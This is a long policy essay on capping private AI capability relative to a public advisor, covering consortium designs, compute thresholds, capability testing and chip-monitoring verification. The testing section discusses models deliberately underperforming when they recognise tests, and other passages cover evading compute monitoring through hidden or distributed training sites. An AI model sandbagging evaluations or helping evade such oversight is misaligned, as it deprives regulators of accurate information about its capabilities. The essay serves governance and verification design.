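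The United States gave up its majority peacefully because it had promised in 1964 to renegotiate. MacAskill's draft treaty copies this promise and requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But in 1964 everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink. If AGI made the lead grow, the United States would have less reason to compromise at the end of those five years than at the start. It would probably be wiser to settle the permanent terms before anyone has AGI, or at least to make the interim powers expire automatically.

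Intelsat's rules against price discrimination meant that when competition forced prices down in rich countries, they also fell in poor countries. Similar rules could require an AI consortium to offer the same service at the same price to a finance ministry and a tenant.

The comparison with Intelsat is weaker on whether the developer would withhold its AI from others. Intelsat earned money by carrying other people's calls, and an idle satellite channel gave its owner no advantage. An AI model, however, can be worth more to its owner if nobody else has it. Intelsat's exclusive position also never covered military communications, and the armed forces built their own systems. Governments would presumably want a similar exception for AI, where it would matter much more.

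### The developer above the ceiling

All of the exclusive designs share a difficulty. Let $E$ be the capability of the exempt developer's best model. Even where the floor equals the ceiling, the consortium's own lead over the public is

$$E - F,$$

and nothing in these proposals limits it. The public gets what the consortium decides to release.

Anthropic's lead has averaged about 5 points. If a consortium improved its models at the recent rate of 29 points a year and took a year to release each one, the public would be 29 points behind. If a cautious consortium improved its models half as fast, the public would be 14.5 points behind, nearly three times the current gap.

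A consortium could object that people do not need its strongest models. Belfield compares the consortium to a central plant that sends low-enriched uranium to power stations under inspection. A power station loses nothing by using fuel too weak for a bomb, but a litigant with a weaker advisor may lose to an opponent with a stronger one. Member governments and the contractor are the most likely to have the stronger one. If Anthropic or OpenAI won the contract, the engineers who now have the best private models might continue to have the best models.

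Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) sets out the wider objection that a single project would concentrate power. Competing developers sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money, because otherwise they lose customers. A monopoly lacks that incentive. Fewer outsiders would also have the skill to notice misconduct, such as someone secretly training the AI to be loyal to one person. The project would probably work so closely with the US government that neither would check the other.

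The same note suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them, and barring the project from buying advertising, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians. Forethought regards these remedies as weaker than competition, because a company has to compete to survive while the project could change its own rules. Its best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, though it is very unsure. *AI centralization and the One Ring* adds that everyone else would be at the project's mercy even if it behaved well. An international coalition would be better than a single country, but on this view it would still lack legitimacy unless citizens had properly consented to it.

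MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, go further and argue that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in all but name. It might hand power back by publishing its models or giving the weights to political leaders, but "that would be the project's choice". They nevertheless favour an international project, because several governments can restrain each other. In a rough illustration, they suppose a 20% chance that the leader of a democratic country would try to turn the project into an autocracy. If that took the cooperation of $n$ countries, and their leaders' intentions were independent, the chance would be

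$$0.2^n.$$

With four countries this is 0.16%. The reply is good if $n$ is four or more, but $n$ depends on the voting rules. If six of the nine founders have to agree, the chance is below 0.01%. If the United States can act alone, as it might under the draft treaty, the chance is 20%. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since the same political movement can win elections in several countries within a few years.

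### Whether anyone should have an exemption

Another objection is that fair voting among the members doesn't make stronger models safe. If the ceiling exists because nobody knows how to control such models, an international laboratory doesn't know either, and a model that escapes human control is equally dangerous whoever built it. The consortium should not build models just above the ceiling if nobody can tell whether they are safe, and if they are safe, it is hard to explain why countries may not build them for their own hospitals and armies. A ban without exceptions is probably also easier to defend in public than one that asks most countries to trust a few.

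Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at MIRI, take roughly this approach. They propose an agreement led by the United States and China to halt dangerous advances in AI until development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe. People would keep access to current, safe AI, and no consortium would develop AI above the limit in the meantime. This would help a public advisor because $E$ could not lawfully pull away from $F$.

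Hausenloy and colleagues would answer that the danger comes from how developers build AI, and that MAGIC would build it differently, starting with models no stronger than existing ones and stopping if it could not prove them safe. This is a fair reply if the consortium keeps to that plan. But MAGIC's members would be paying for scientific breakthroughs, and the pressure to accept a weaker proof of safety would grow with each year that passed without one.

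MacAskill replies that a monopoly with no rival close behind could pause for months at the most dangerous stage, when AI was good enough to help with safety research but not yet beyond control. To get that far ahead, the project would first train much larger models than companies would have. MacAskill accepts that AGI would arrive sooner as a result and considers the extra control worth it. Whether it is worth it depends on the members agreeing to pause, and a government that had joined to beat China might refuse.

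Both replies give reasons to prefer one careful developer to several hurried ones. That claim is weaker but more plausible than the claim that an exemption is safe, which neither reply establishes. A complete halt would be the safer choice if governments could enforce it, but if they could not, a consortium might be better than an open race.

### A consortium bound by its own releases

A consortium could be exempt from the limit on building models and still be subject to a limit on using them. None of these proposals includes such a rule, but Brinton's rule for companies can be adapted. Let $U(t)$ be the best model that anyone may use on day $t$ for anything except testing and approved safety research, and let $F(t)$ be the public floor on that day. The rule would be

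$$U(t) \le F(t).$$

The consortium could train a stronger model and study it in a sealed data centre. Its staff, contractor and member governments would have to use the same model as everyone else for their ordinary work, including research on the next model.

The release might work as follows.

1. The consortium finishes a model and locks the weights with a divided key. Some parts of the key go to countries or courts outside the founding group, so that the founders cannot unlock the model by themselves.
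2. Examiners from outside the consortium test the model in the sealed data centre.
3. If it passes, everyone gets access on the same day, on the terms that make an advisor a floor, including a guaranteed allowance of computing time.
4. If it fails, nobody may use it except to study what is wrong with it.
5. Members can hold back a model that has passed only by a vote of two thirds, including two thirds of the founders, and must then do without it themselves.

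The last step reverses the voting rule in MacAskill's plan, so the United States could no longer block a release alone. It would also gain little by trying to block one.

The rule suits a monopoly better than it suits competing companies, because a consortium with no lawful rival has less reason to cut its safety tests short.

Some models would be too dangerous to release but useful enough that the consortium would still want to run them. If one could find flaws in the world's software, the consortium might run it in the sealed data centre and publish only the repairs, as Anthropic does on a small scale with its free scans. It could develop and share vaccines in a similar way. This approach would not work for military uses, because a weapon or battle plan that everyone shares gives nobody an advantage. If members insisted on an exception for defence, they would restore the private lead in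 military competition, where it is most dangerous.

Persuading the United States to join would also be hard. MacAskill's case to Washington is that the project would entrench American dominance through a monopoly that America largely controls, and a strict release rule would remove most of that advantage. The other founders would have more reason to push for such a consortium, and they have some leverage because American chips depend on Dutch machines and Asian factories. A compromise might give member governments each new model 90 days before the public, a somewhat longer lead than Anthropic's staff have had on average.

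## Where to set the cap and how to measure it

Any rule that ties private AI to the public advisor, whether it binds a company or a consortium, works only if someone can tell which of two models is stronger. The law has to define "no stronger than the public model" before an inspector can apply it. "The public model" could mean the weights the government paid for, or the service people get, with its refusals and limited allowance. "Stronger" could mean stronger on average or stronger at anything at all. The law also has to cover cases where two models are so close that no test can separate them.

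### Compute, test scores and permitted use

A developer can calculate a model's training compute in advance, so a regulator using a compute limit can refuse permission before training starts. The weakness of such a limit is that the same amount of compute can produce very different models. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, produced xAI's Grok 4. Yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that assessments did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

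A limit on test scores comes closer to limiting the quality of advice, which is what the counterweight argument is about. But examiners can test a model only after it has been at least partly trained. The score may also understate the model's ability, because the examiners used the model badly or the model held back.

A limit on use applies every day after training ends, and in its strictest form it needs no measure of strength. If a company may run only the public model, an inspector only has to confirm that the weights on its chips are the public weights, which a computer can do by comparing short codes calculated from the files. A company that passes this check might still get much more out of the same weights by running them for longer or building better tools around them. A bank that trains the public model further on its own contracts would fail, even if the new version were worse at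 everything else. The law would then need a list of approved variants, and somebody would have to test them.

### The proposed thresholds

Most proposed caps limit training compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found thresholds from $10^{21}$ FLOP, in a treaty drafted by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to $10^{25}$, proposed by the campaign group PauseAI. Under Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, only a joint international laboratory could build a model above $10^{23}$ FLOP, and nobody could build one above $2.5 \times 10^{25}$.

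MIRI's draft agreement (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*) also has more than one threshold, including a separate limit for post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. The last column of the table compares each figure with Grok 4.

| Proposal | Date | Threshold (FLOP) | Above the threshold | Share of Grok 4's compute |
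|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | October 2023 | $10^{24}$ | Only the consortium may train | 1/500 |
| Bilge's treaty | By early 2025 | $10^{23}$ | Only the joint laboratory may train | 1/5,000 |
| Bilge's treaty | By early 2025 | $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ | Nobody may train | 1/20 |
| MIRI's draft | November 2025 | $10^{22}$ | Training needs approval and monitoring | 1/50,000 |
| MIRI's draft | November 2025 | $10^{23}$, post-training only | Nobody may train | 1/5,000 |
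| MIRI's draft | November 2025 | $10^{24}$ | Nobody may train | 1/500 |
| Forethought's plan | January 2026 | $10^{27}$ | Training needs the project's approval | 2 times |

All of these limits except Forethought's are far below the compute used to train current models. GPT-4, from 2023, took 21 times the compute MIRI's limit allows, according to Epoch AI's estimate in *Models over 1e25 FLOP*. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would do enormous harm. They also point out that some near-frontier models of 2025 were only slightly above it. DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

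With a limit this low, the public advisor could be more capable than any new model the law allows. MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing AI, so the advisor could be a 2026 model that nobody may lawfully train again. The gap between public and private AI would then depend entirely on the stronger models that companies had already built.

Forethought's limit may be too high to constrain any company yet, though nobody outside the companies can be sure. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that Anthropic's Mythos took about $10^{27}$ FLOP, and *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* suggests $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ for Mythos 5. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released this year took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, including some that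 advanced the frontier. A forum thread, backslashN's Shortform (2026), adds that this figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replies there that Mythos and Fable could still have used more, since McCandlish's statement covers only "most" models.

A regulator who had to tie the cap to Fable's training compute would therefore face uncertainty of a factor of ten or more. Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores, but its estimates for models with known compute were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that the companies could publish the real figures right away.

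McCandlish concludes that compute tracks the frontier less closely than people expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. A legal threshold of $10^{26}$ would miss some capable models. The threshold in Anthropic's June framework is a tenth of that, and McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most developers.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), however, found that advances at the frontier came mainly from compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied, while methods shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times as efficient. That would make compute a fairly good measure of the frontier as a whole. But the study also found that developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for the same capability. Under a limit of $10^{24}$, the most efficient developer could build a model that the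 least efficient one would need $6.1 \times 10^{25}$ to match. This is a serious flaw in a cap meant to keep private developers level with the public, because the company with the best methods is probably the one that most needs restraining.

### How fast a threshold wears out

Methods also improve over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor $g$ each year, a model that takes $C_0$ today will take

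$$\frac{C_0}{g^t}$$

after $t$ years. The table starts from $10^{24}$ FLOP. Its last column shows how long the run would take on 16 leading chips, the most that MIRI's draft would let anyone keep outside a monitored site. (The calculation assumes $10^{15}$ operations per second for each chip and 40% utilisation.) Today the run would take about five years on those chips.

| Annual fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | Run on 16 chips after two years |
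|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 200 days |
| 10-fold | $1.0 \times 10^{23}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{22}$ | 18 days |
| 20-fold | $5.0 \times 10^{22}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ | 4.5 days |
| 60-fold | $1.7 \times 10^{22}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 12 hours |

*The Closing Window* cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold, a range that is so wide mainly because the studies measure different things. At 3-fold, a government has some years to adjust the rules, but at 60-fold, a hobbyist could do a forbidden training run overnight after only two years.

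The low figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the study's result as a halving of the required compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a fall of $2^{12/8.4} \approx 2.7$-fold a year, with an interval of roughly 2- to 6-fold. The study counts only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, so it leaves out reasoning and most of what developers now do afterwards.

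The high figure comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Using models from 2023 to 2025, Scher found the smallest training run that had yet reached each level on an index of ten benchmarks and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median across the levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Figures for single levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Scher's own best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

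Commenters objected that such a wide spread shows the method is unreliable, and that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. One of these critics still predicted a fall of about 13-fold in a year for one DeepSeek model's score, which is not far from Scher's 20-fold.

Part of the gain in Scher's data comes from using less compute to train models and more to run them. A Qwen model beat one released seven and a half months earlier that had taken about ten times as much compute to train. But the newer model took more compute to run because it wrote far longer answers, and a training threshold doesn't count that extra compute.

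Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold progress a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold, and attributes much of it to better training data. A small model can also learn from a large model's outputs, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the larger model it learned from and used 3% as much training compute.

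Growth in compute may explain some of the rest, because certain methods help more in larger runs. In one experiment the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Progress can therefore look fast just because runs are getting larger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this distorts the figures much less if companies measure their progress every few months, as they probably do.

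For a cap, the relevant rate is how quickly others can cheaply match a known capability, so the higher estimates are more relevant. But a cap would also change that rate. If compute were frozen, methods that help only in larger runs would stop adding much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capability then stagnates, though it adds that researchers might learn to make better use of small runs instead. There would also be fewer strong models to distil from. However, AI is doing a growing share of the research, which could speed progress up. It seems reasonable to plan for about 10-fold a year and review that figure often enough to notice if it is wrong.

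### What a falling threshold does to lawful users

A regulator can respond to better methods by lowering the threshold. This holds capability steady for developers who use the best methods and reduces it for everyone else.

Suppose the cap starts at $10^{25}$ FLOP, somewhat above the $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ used to train Apertus. If the regulator lowers it 3-fold a year, then after five months the Swiss institutes that trained Apertus lose the right to repeat that training run. If the regulator lowers it 60-fold a year, they lose that right after six weeks. The repeat would produce a model no stronger than the one they have already published. They could switch to newer methods, but companies keep many of the best ones secret, and MIRI's draft would restrict research on better algorithms to slow the cap's erosion.

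A falling threshold also makes planning difficult. A university that spends a year raising money for a model cannot know whether training it will still be legal when the chips arrive. The regulator could reduce this uncertainty by judging each training run by the threshold in force on the day of the application.

Frequent reviews keep each change small. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments meet at least once a year, but at a 60-fold annual rate, the threshold would be 60 times too loose after a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revisions as often as every couple of months, which would keep the error to about 2-fold even at that rate.

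Someone also has to work out the new compute threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests lowering it whenever a model reaches a given score on broad tests with less compute than any earlier model, and adding a safety margin because the tests are imprecise. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, offer a way to convert between compute and test scores. Using about 7,000 versions of models, they estimated the score that the best developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, estimates from older models still held for newer ones, with errors under 2%. In mathematical reasoning, the score reachable with the same compute kept rising. A regulator using this method could have kept the same conversion for those four benchmarks but would have had to keep revising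 it for mathematics. The method works only for models whose compute is known, which is another reason to make companies disclose it.

### Tests of the finished model

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure somewhere between compute and capability on 22 November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Pachocki wants the labs to agree on a shared limit on pretraining loss until they are better at monitoring and understanding their models. Loss measures how badly a raw model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the word or piece of a word that actually came next, the loss over $N$ of them is

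$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i.$$

A better model has a lower loss, so this cap would set a minimum loss. Unlike a compute limit, it would restrict efficient and wasteful developers equally.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December that the limit would not work. The main reason, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), is that reinforcement learning now drives the gains in capability. This stage comes after pretraining and rewards a model for good results. Each lab also measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so loss levels can't be compared across labs.

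An outside body could solve the units problem by scoring every raw model on the same secret text. Reinforcement learning is the harder problem, since a company could take a raw model that just meets the limit and train it with reinforcement learning for a year. Still, Anthropic's own figures suggest that a regulator could learn something about a model's capability from its loss. Its unreleased November model had a much lower loss than earlier ones and also scored well above Fable 5.2 on general capability.

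The remaining option is to test what the finished model can do. Scholefield and colleagues describe such testing as an immature science, in which a change of prompt can shift the score significantly, and quote AISI as saying that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. But checking a model against a cap tied to a public model is easier than certifying its safety, because examiners don't have to foresee everything that could go wrong. They can give both models the same secret tasks and see which does better.

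The conditions should differ, though. Examiners should test the public advisor as people get it, with its refusals and normal allowance, and the private model at its best, with good tools and plenty of computing time. The rule is then

$$P_{\text{best}} \le F_{\text{as supplied}} + m,$$

where $m$ is a margin for measurement error.

With existing scores, that margin would have to be large. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154 on the group's public index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, or about 3.4 points either way. If two models have independent errors of that size, the error in the difference between them is about $\sqrt{2} \times 3.4 \approx 4.8$ points. Fable 5.2 scored 174 a year later, according to Stewart, so 4.8 points is about three months of progress. Anthropic's average lead of nine weeks would be too small to detect reliably. A dedicated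 test that gave both models identical questions should be much more precise. Unless the test reduced the error to a few weeks of progress, a capability cap would permit most of the lead it was supposed to remove.

A model may also do badly on purpose. In an ordinary safety test, the developer usually has some interest in finding out what its model can do, but under a cap it profits from a low score and might train the model to fail whenever it recognises a test. Volkswagen did the equivalent with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests. A model might also learn to fail tests without anyone intending it, if training rewarded it for getting past examiners.

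This undermines the usual way of reading test results. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. If models can fail deliberately, a low score is much weaker evidence of safety.

Examiners can respond by disguising tests as ordinary work, for example by using tasks that the company's staff gave the model the week before. They can also train the model briefly on similar tasks, since a model hiding a skill should improve much faster than one that has to learn it. They can check training records too. If a model took ten times the public model's compute but scores slightly lower, either its training was very inefficient or the score is wrong. None of these methods is dependable against a model that is much better at spotting tests than people are at disguising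 them, so the law should probably require the developer to prove that a suspect model is below the ceiling.

### Systems that excel in one field

A cap that forbids private systems from being better than the public advisor at anything would outlaw a chess program that runs on a phone, because it plays better chess than any public advisor. If the cap applies only to an average score, a bank could own the world's best system for trading bonds, provided the system scores low enough on other tasks to keep its average under the cap.

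A high compute limit avoids most of this problem. Epoch AI looked for publicly disclosed biology, audio and game-playing models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP and found none. A lower limit would catch some models in these fields. Training EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3 took slightly more than $10^{24}$ FLOP in 2024, so MIRI's limit would have forbidden it. *The Closing Window* proposes allowing some training runs in narrow, safe fields, with monitoring to confirm that the developer trains only what the regulator approved.

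Some narrow fields are unsafe. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP, but lowered the threshold to $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A cap on competitive advantage could work the same way. The law would name the fields in which a private lead gives power over other people, such as AI research, cyber attack and political persuasion, and require a separate test for each. Only the general limit would apply in other fields. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows that separate measurement is possible at least for cyber ability, where the best model with published weights trails the best closed models by six to seven months.

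Trading would be much harder to test. It can take months to learn whether a forecast was right, and a firm's advantage may come from private data that no examiner has. The cap should probably exempt narrow trading systems. Investment firms had private pricing models long before chatbots existed, and a system that only prices bonds cannot build its own successor. The drawback is that premise 4 would stay false in finance.

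Companies would then have a reason to call general models narrow. Examiners can test for this by giving a supposedly narrow model tasks outside its field. If a hospital's scan-reading system can also write a decent legal brief, it is a general model and the general limit should apply.

### Fixed, scheduled and indexed ceilings

However the law measures the ceiling, it also has to say when the ceiling moves.

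| Ceiling | When it moves | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | When the law or treaty changes | Legislators or member governments | Better methods wear out a compute limit |
| Scheduled | On published dates | Legislators set the timetable, an agency may delay it | Errors in the forecast add up |
| Indexed to the public model | When the public advisor improves | Whoever chooses the advisor | Someone has to exceed it first |

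Few compute ceilings would be completely fixed. The governments in MIRI's agreement could change its thresholds, and the European Commission can update the EU's figure without a new vote on the whole Act. In Forethought's plan, the international project may change the limit as algorithms improve, so it would decide how much compute its own competitors could use.

With a schedule, developers know what to expect, but it works only if the forecast behind it is correct. If the schedule lowers a compute limit 3-fold a year while the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, the limit is $(10/3)^2 \approx 11$ times too high after two years.

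An indexed ceiling follows the public advisor's score, so it is the only one of the three designed to keep $C$ equal to $F$. This creates a problem the other two don't have. Suppose Fable 5.2 is the public advisor and the law limits everyone to its score of 174. To raise the floor to 180, somebody has to train a model that scores 180, which is illegal until that model becomes the public advisor. If nobody may train it, the floor stays at 174.

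An exempt developer could build each upgrade, but it would be hard to keep that developer from using its lead. Alternatively, the government could hold a competition for each upgrade. It would permit several companies to each train a candidate in a sealed data centre, make the best candidate that passed its safety tests the public advisor, and require the other companies to delete theirs. The government would have to pay the losers, since few companies would spend a billion dollars on a model they might have to destroy.

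The third option is to let every developer go slightly above the public model. With headroom $h$, the rule becomes

$$C(t) = F(t) + h.$$

If each new public model uses all of the headroom and an upgrade takes $w$ weeks, the ceiling rises by $52h/w$ points a year. On Anthropic's index, 5 points of headroom and an upgrade every nine weeks would give

$$\frac{52 \times 5}{9} \approx 29 \text{ points a year}.$$

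This cap would change almost nothing, because it would allow Anthropic's current rate of progress and current average lead. With one upgrade a year, the same headroom would slow progress to 5 points a year and still let private developers stay up to 5 points ahead.

Indexing the cap to the public advisor also gives unusual power to whoever buys or supplies the advisor. If a finance ministry skips an upgrade to save money, it freezes the cap for the whole country. The company that supplies the advisor could hold back its rivals by delivering upgrades late.

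The law would also have to specify which public model sets the cap. If the cap is tied to the official advisor and a foreign developer publishes the weights of a more capable model, anyone who uses that free download breaks the law. If the cap is tied to the best model that anyone can get, foreign developers can raise it by publishing a better one. The second option fits the counterweight argument better, because a model everyone can download gives nobody a private lead, except through better hardware to run it. A government that wants the cap for safety would presumably insist on the first.

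An indexed ceiling should follow the public model's test scores, not its training compute. Otherwise a government that wasted compute on its advisor would raise the limit for companies with better methods. The regulator could still use compute to decide which training runs to examine. If tests and disclosures suggest that the most efficient developer could match the public advisor with $10^{25}$ FLOP, smaller runs could go ahead unexamined, while larger ones would have to pause at intervals for testing and end if they reached the ceiling. The regulator would lower this compute threshold as methods improved. Under this rule, the Swiss institutes would have to accept examiners, but they could still train their model.

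## Verifying the cap by monitoring computing power

A regulator can examine only the training runs it knows about, and a developer that means to exceed the cap will hide its plans. Most proposals for catching such a developer rely on compute monitoring, which means tracking AI chips and how their owners use them. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips that come from very few factories, as much power as a small town and a large staff, so a forbidden run leaves evidence in several places.

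The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues contains the most detailed monitoring system so far. A technical body would run it under a council that at first consists of the United States and China. The agreement would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s (an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022), or other chips with no more speed or memory in total, outside a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement likens them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

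### From the factory to the register

Chip production is the easiest stage to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that only three firms make the fast memory AI chips need, and that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would follow each AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. They would also monitor memory production to check the chip count. Any factory they could not track would have to stop making AI chips. The main gap is China's growing domestic supply chain, where outsiders would have to trust official figures until inspectors were inside the plants. Secret factories are a smaller worry, because Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build one for frontier chips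 today.

Chips already sold are harder to account for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them, but it looked only for very large sites and matched only 15% to a particular building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unexplained. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Governments could do better than outside researchers because they can demand sales records from chipmakers and server companies, though those records don't show where smuggled chips went after the first false buyer.

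Each country would have 120 days to register its clusters, including the location and serial number of every chip. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, since otherwise an owner could report a chip as scrap and keep using it.

The register is useful only if inspectors can compare it with the actual chips, so the draft would concentrate chips in fewer places. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters would move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. Inspectors could then count the chips at declared sites, but would have no information about undeclared chips.

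### What an unmonitored site could train

The limit of 16 chips makes sense only in relation to the training runs that the agreement forbids. An H100 can do about $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second at 8-bit precision, a format that stores each number in one byte. If training achieves 50% of that speed, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, 16 chips manage

$$16 \times (1.98 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.5 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{16}\ \text{FLOP per second}.$$

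At that rate the site reaches $10^{22}$ FLOP, where monitoring starts, in 7.3 days. It reaches the absolute limit of $10^{24}$ in two years. A run of $5 \times 10^{26}$, the size of Grok 4's, would take about 1,000 years. At 16-bit precision the chips are half as fast, so all three times double. (The earlier estimate of five years for $10^{24}$ FLOP assumed 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation.)

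The next table repeats the calculation for larger sites. The last two columns give the draft's assessment of how hard each size is to find and the deadline in its appendix for registering clusters of that size.

| H100s on site | Time to $10^{22}$ | Time to $10^{24}$ | Time to $5 \times 10^{26}$ | Finding the site | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | 58 days | Easy | Day 1 |
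| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 1.6 years | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 16 years | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | 160 years | Perhaps quite difficult | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 1,000 years | Difficult | Year 2 |

The deadlines follow the third column closely, except for the largest clusters, which could pass the limit before most inspectors had arrived. A group of 100 chips would need 117 days to reach the absolute limit, and the plan is to register it by day 100. The draft is inconsistent about the smallest clusters, since its main text gives countries 120 days to register everything while the appendix allows two years.

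A cap at the level of a 2026 public advisor would be much easier to verify than MIRI's low cap. If the limit were $10^{26}$ FLOP, even 1,000 hidden chips would need more than three years to reach it, so governments could leave university clusters alone and concentrate on sites visible to satellites. However, better training methods would shorten these times, so the cap and the size of a permitted site would both have to fall.

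### Hidden sites and distributed training

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and concluded that finding hidden sites is the weakest part of verification. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. One automated search of satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres in the world draw more than 10 megawatts, so inspectors could visit them all. But between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and a secret site might not be on any list of data centres.

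A government trying to hide a site might conceal a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A site with 100,000 could repeat Grok 4's training run in two months. They also warn that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. If inspectors tracked new chip production well, their position would improve over time, because a hidden stock could not grow and AI chips are typically useful for only a few years.

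A developer might instead spread a training run over many small sites. This is usually inefficient because chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, but better methods are making it less so. The draft would count separate groups of chips as one cluster if an owner networked them to work together. It would also limit the memory at each unmonitored site, require monitoring for buyers who accumulate chips, and restrict research on distributed training. The first rule is hard to enforce at sites nobody has found, so enforcement would have to rely mostly on the other measures and on reports from staff.

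### Shavit's training records

An inspector in a declared data centre can't tell by looking at rows of identical servers whether they are analysing medical scans or training a forbidden model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a DeepMind language model, proposed the four-step scheme that most later work builds on.

1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip copies the part of the model's weights that is in its memory and stores a short code calculated from the copy.
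2. The developer keeps a full record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the stored codes.
4. For each code, the developer has to produce the training record that led to those weights. The two sides then test the record together, for example by rerunning short stretches of the training.

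The scheme relies on weights having so many possible values that a false record is very unlikely to produce the ones the chip actually held. A true record shows how much compute and what data the run used. Shavit presents this as plausible and leaves how to test for faked records as an open problem.

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. Let $q$ be the share of an owner's chips that took part, and $r$ the chance that such a chip stored a code during the inspection period. If inspectors check $s$ chips at random, their chance of catching the run is

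$$1 - (1 - qr)^s.$$

Shavit assumes that a chip stores a code every ten days on average, which makes $r$ about 0.95 over a month. Suppose that a developer passes MIRI's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP and uses another $10^{24}$ FLOP over the next month. Codes stored before the developer passed the limit aren't evidence of a violation, because the developer could still have stopped in time. The extra training needs about 390 H100s running at full 16-bit speed for the month. If the developer owns 100,000 chips, inspectors have to check about 630 a month for a 90% chance of detecting the violation.

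If all 20.2 million chips in the world are treated as H100s in a single pool, inspectors would have to check about 127,000 a month. Shavit assumes that an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, so this would take about 1,500 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. Shavit's example needed only 232, but it assumed a limit ten times higher and half as many chips. A low cap therefore requires many more inspectors.

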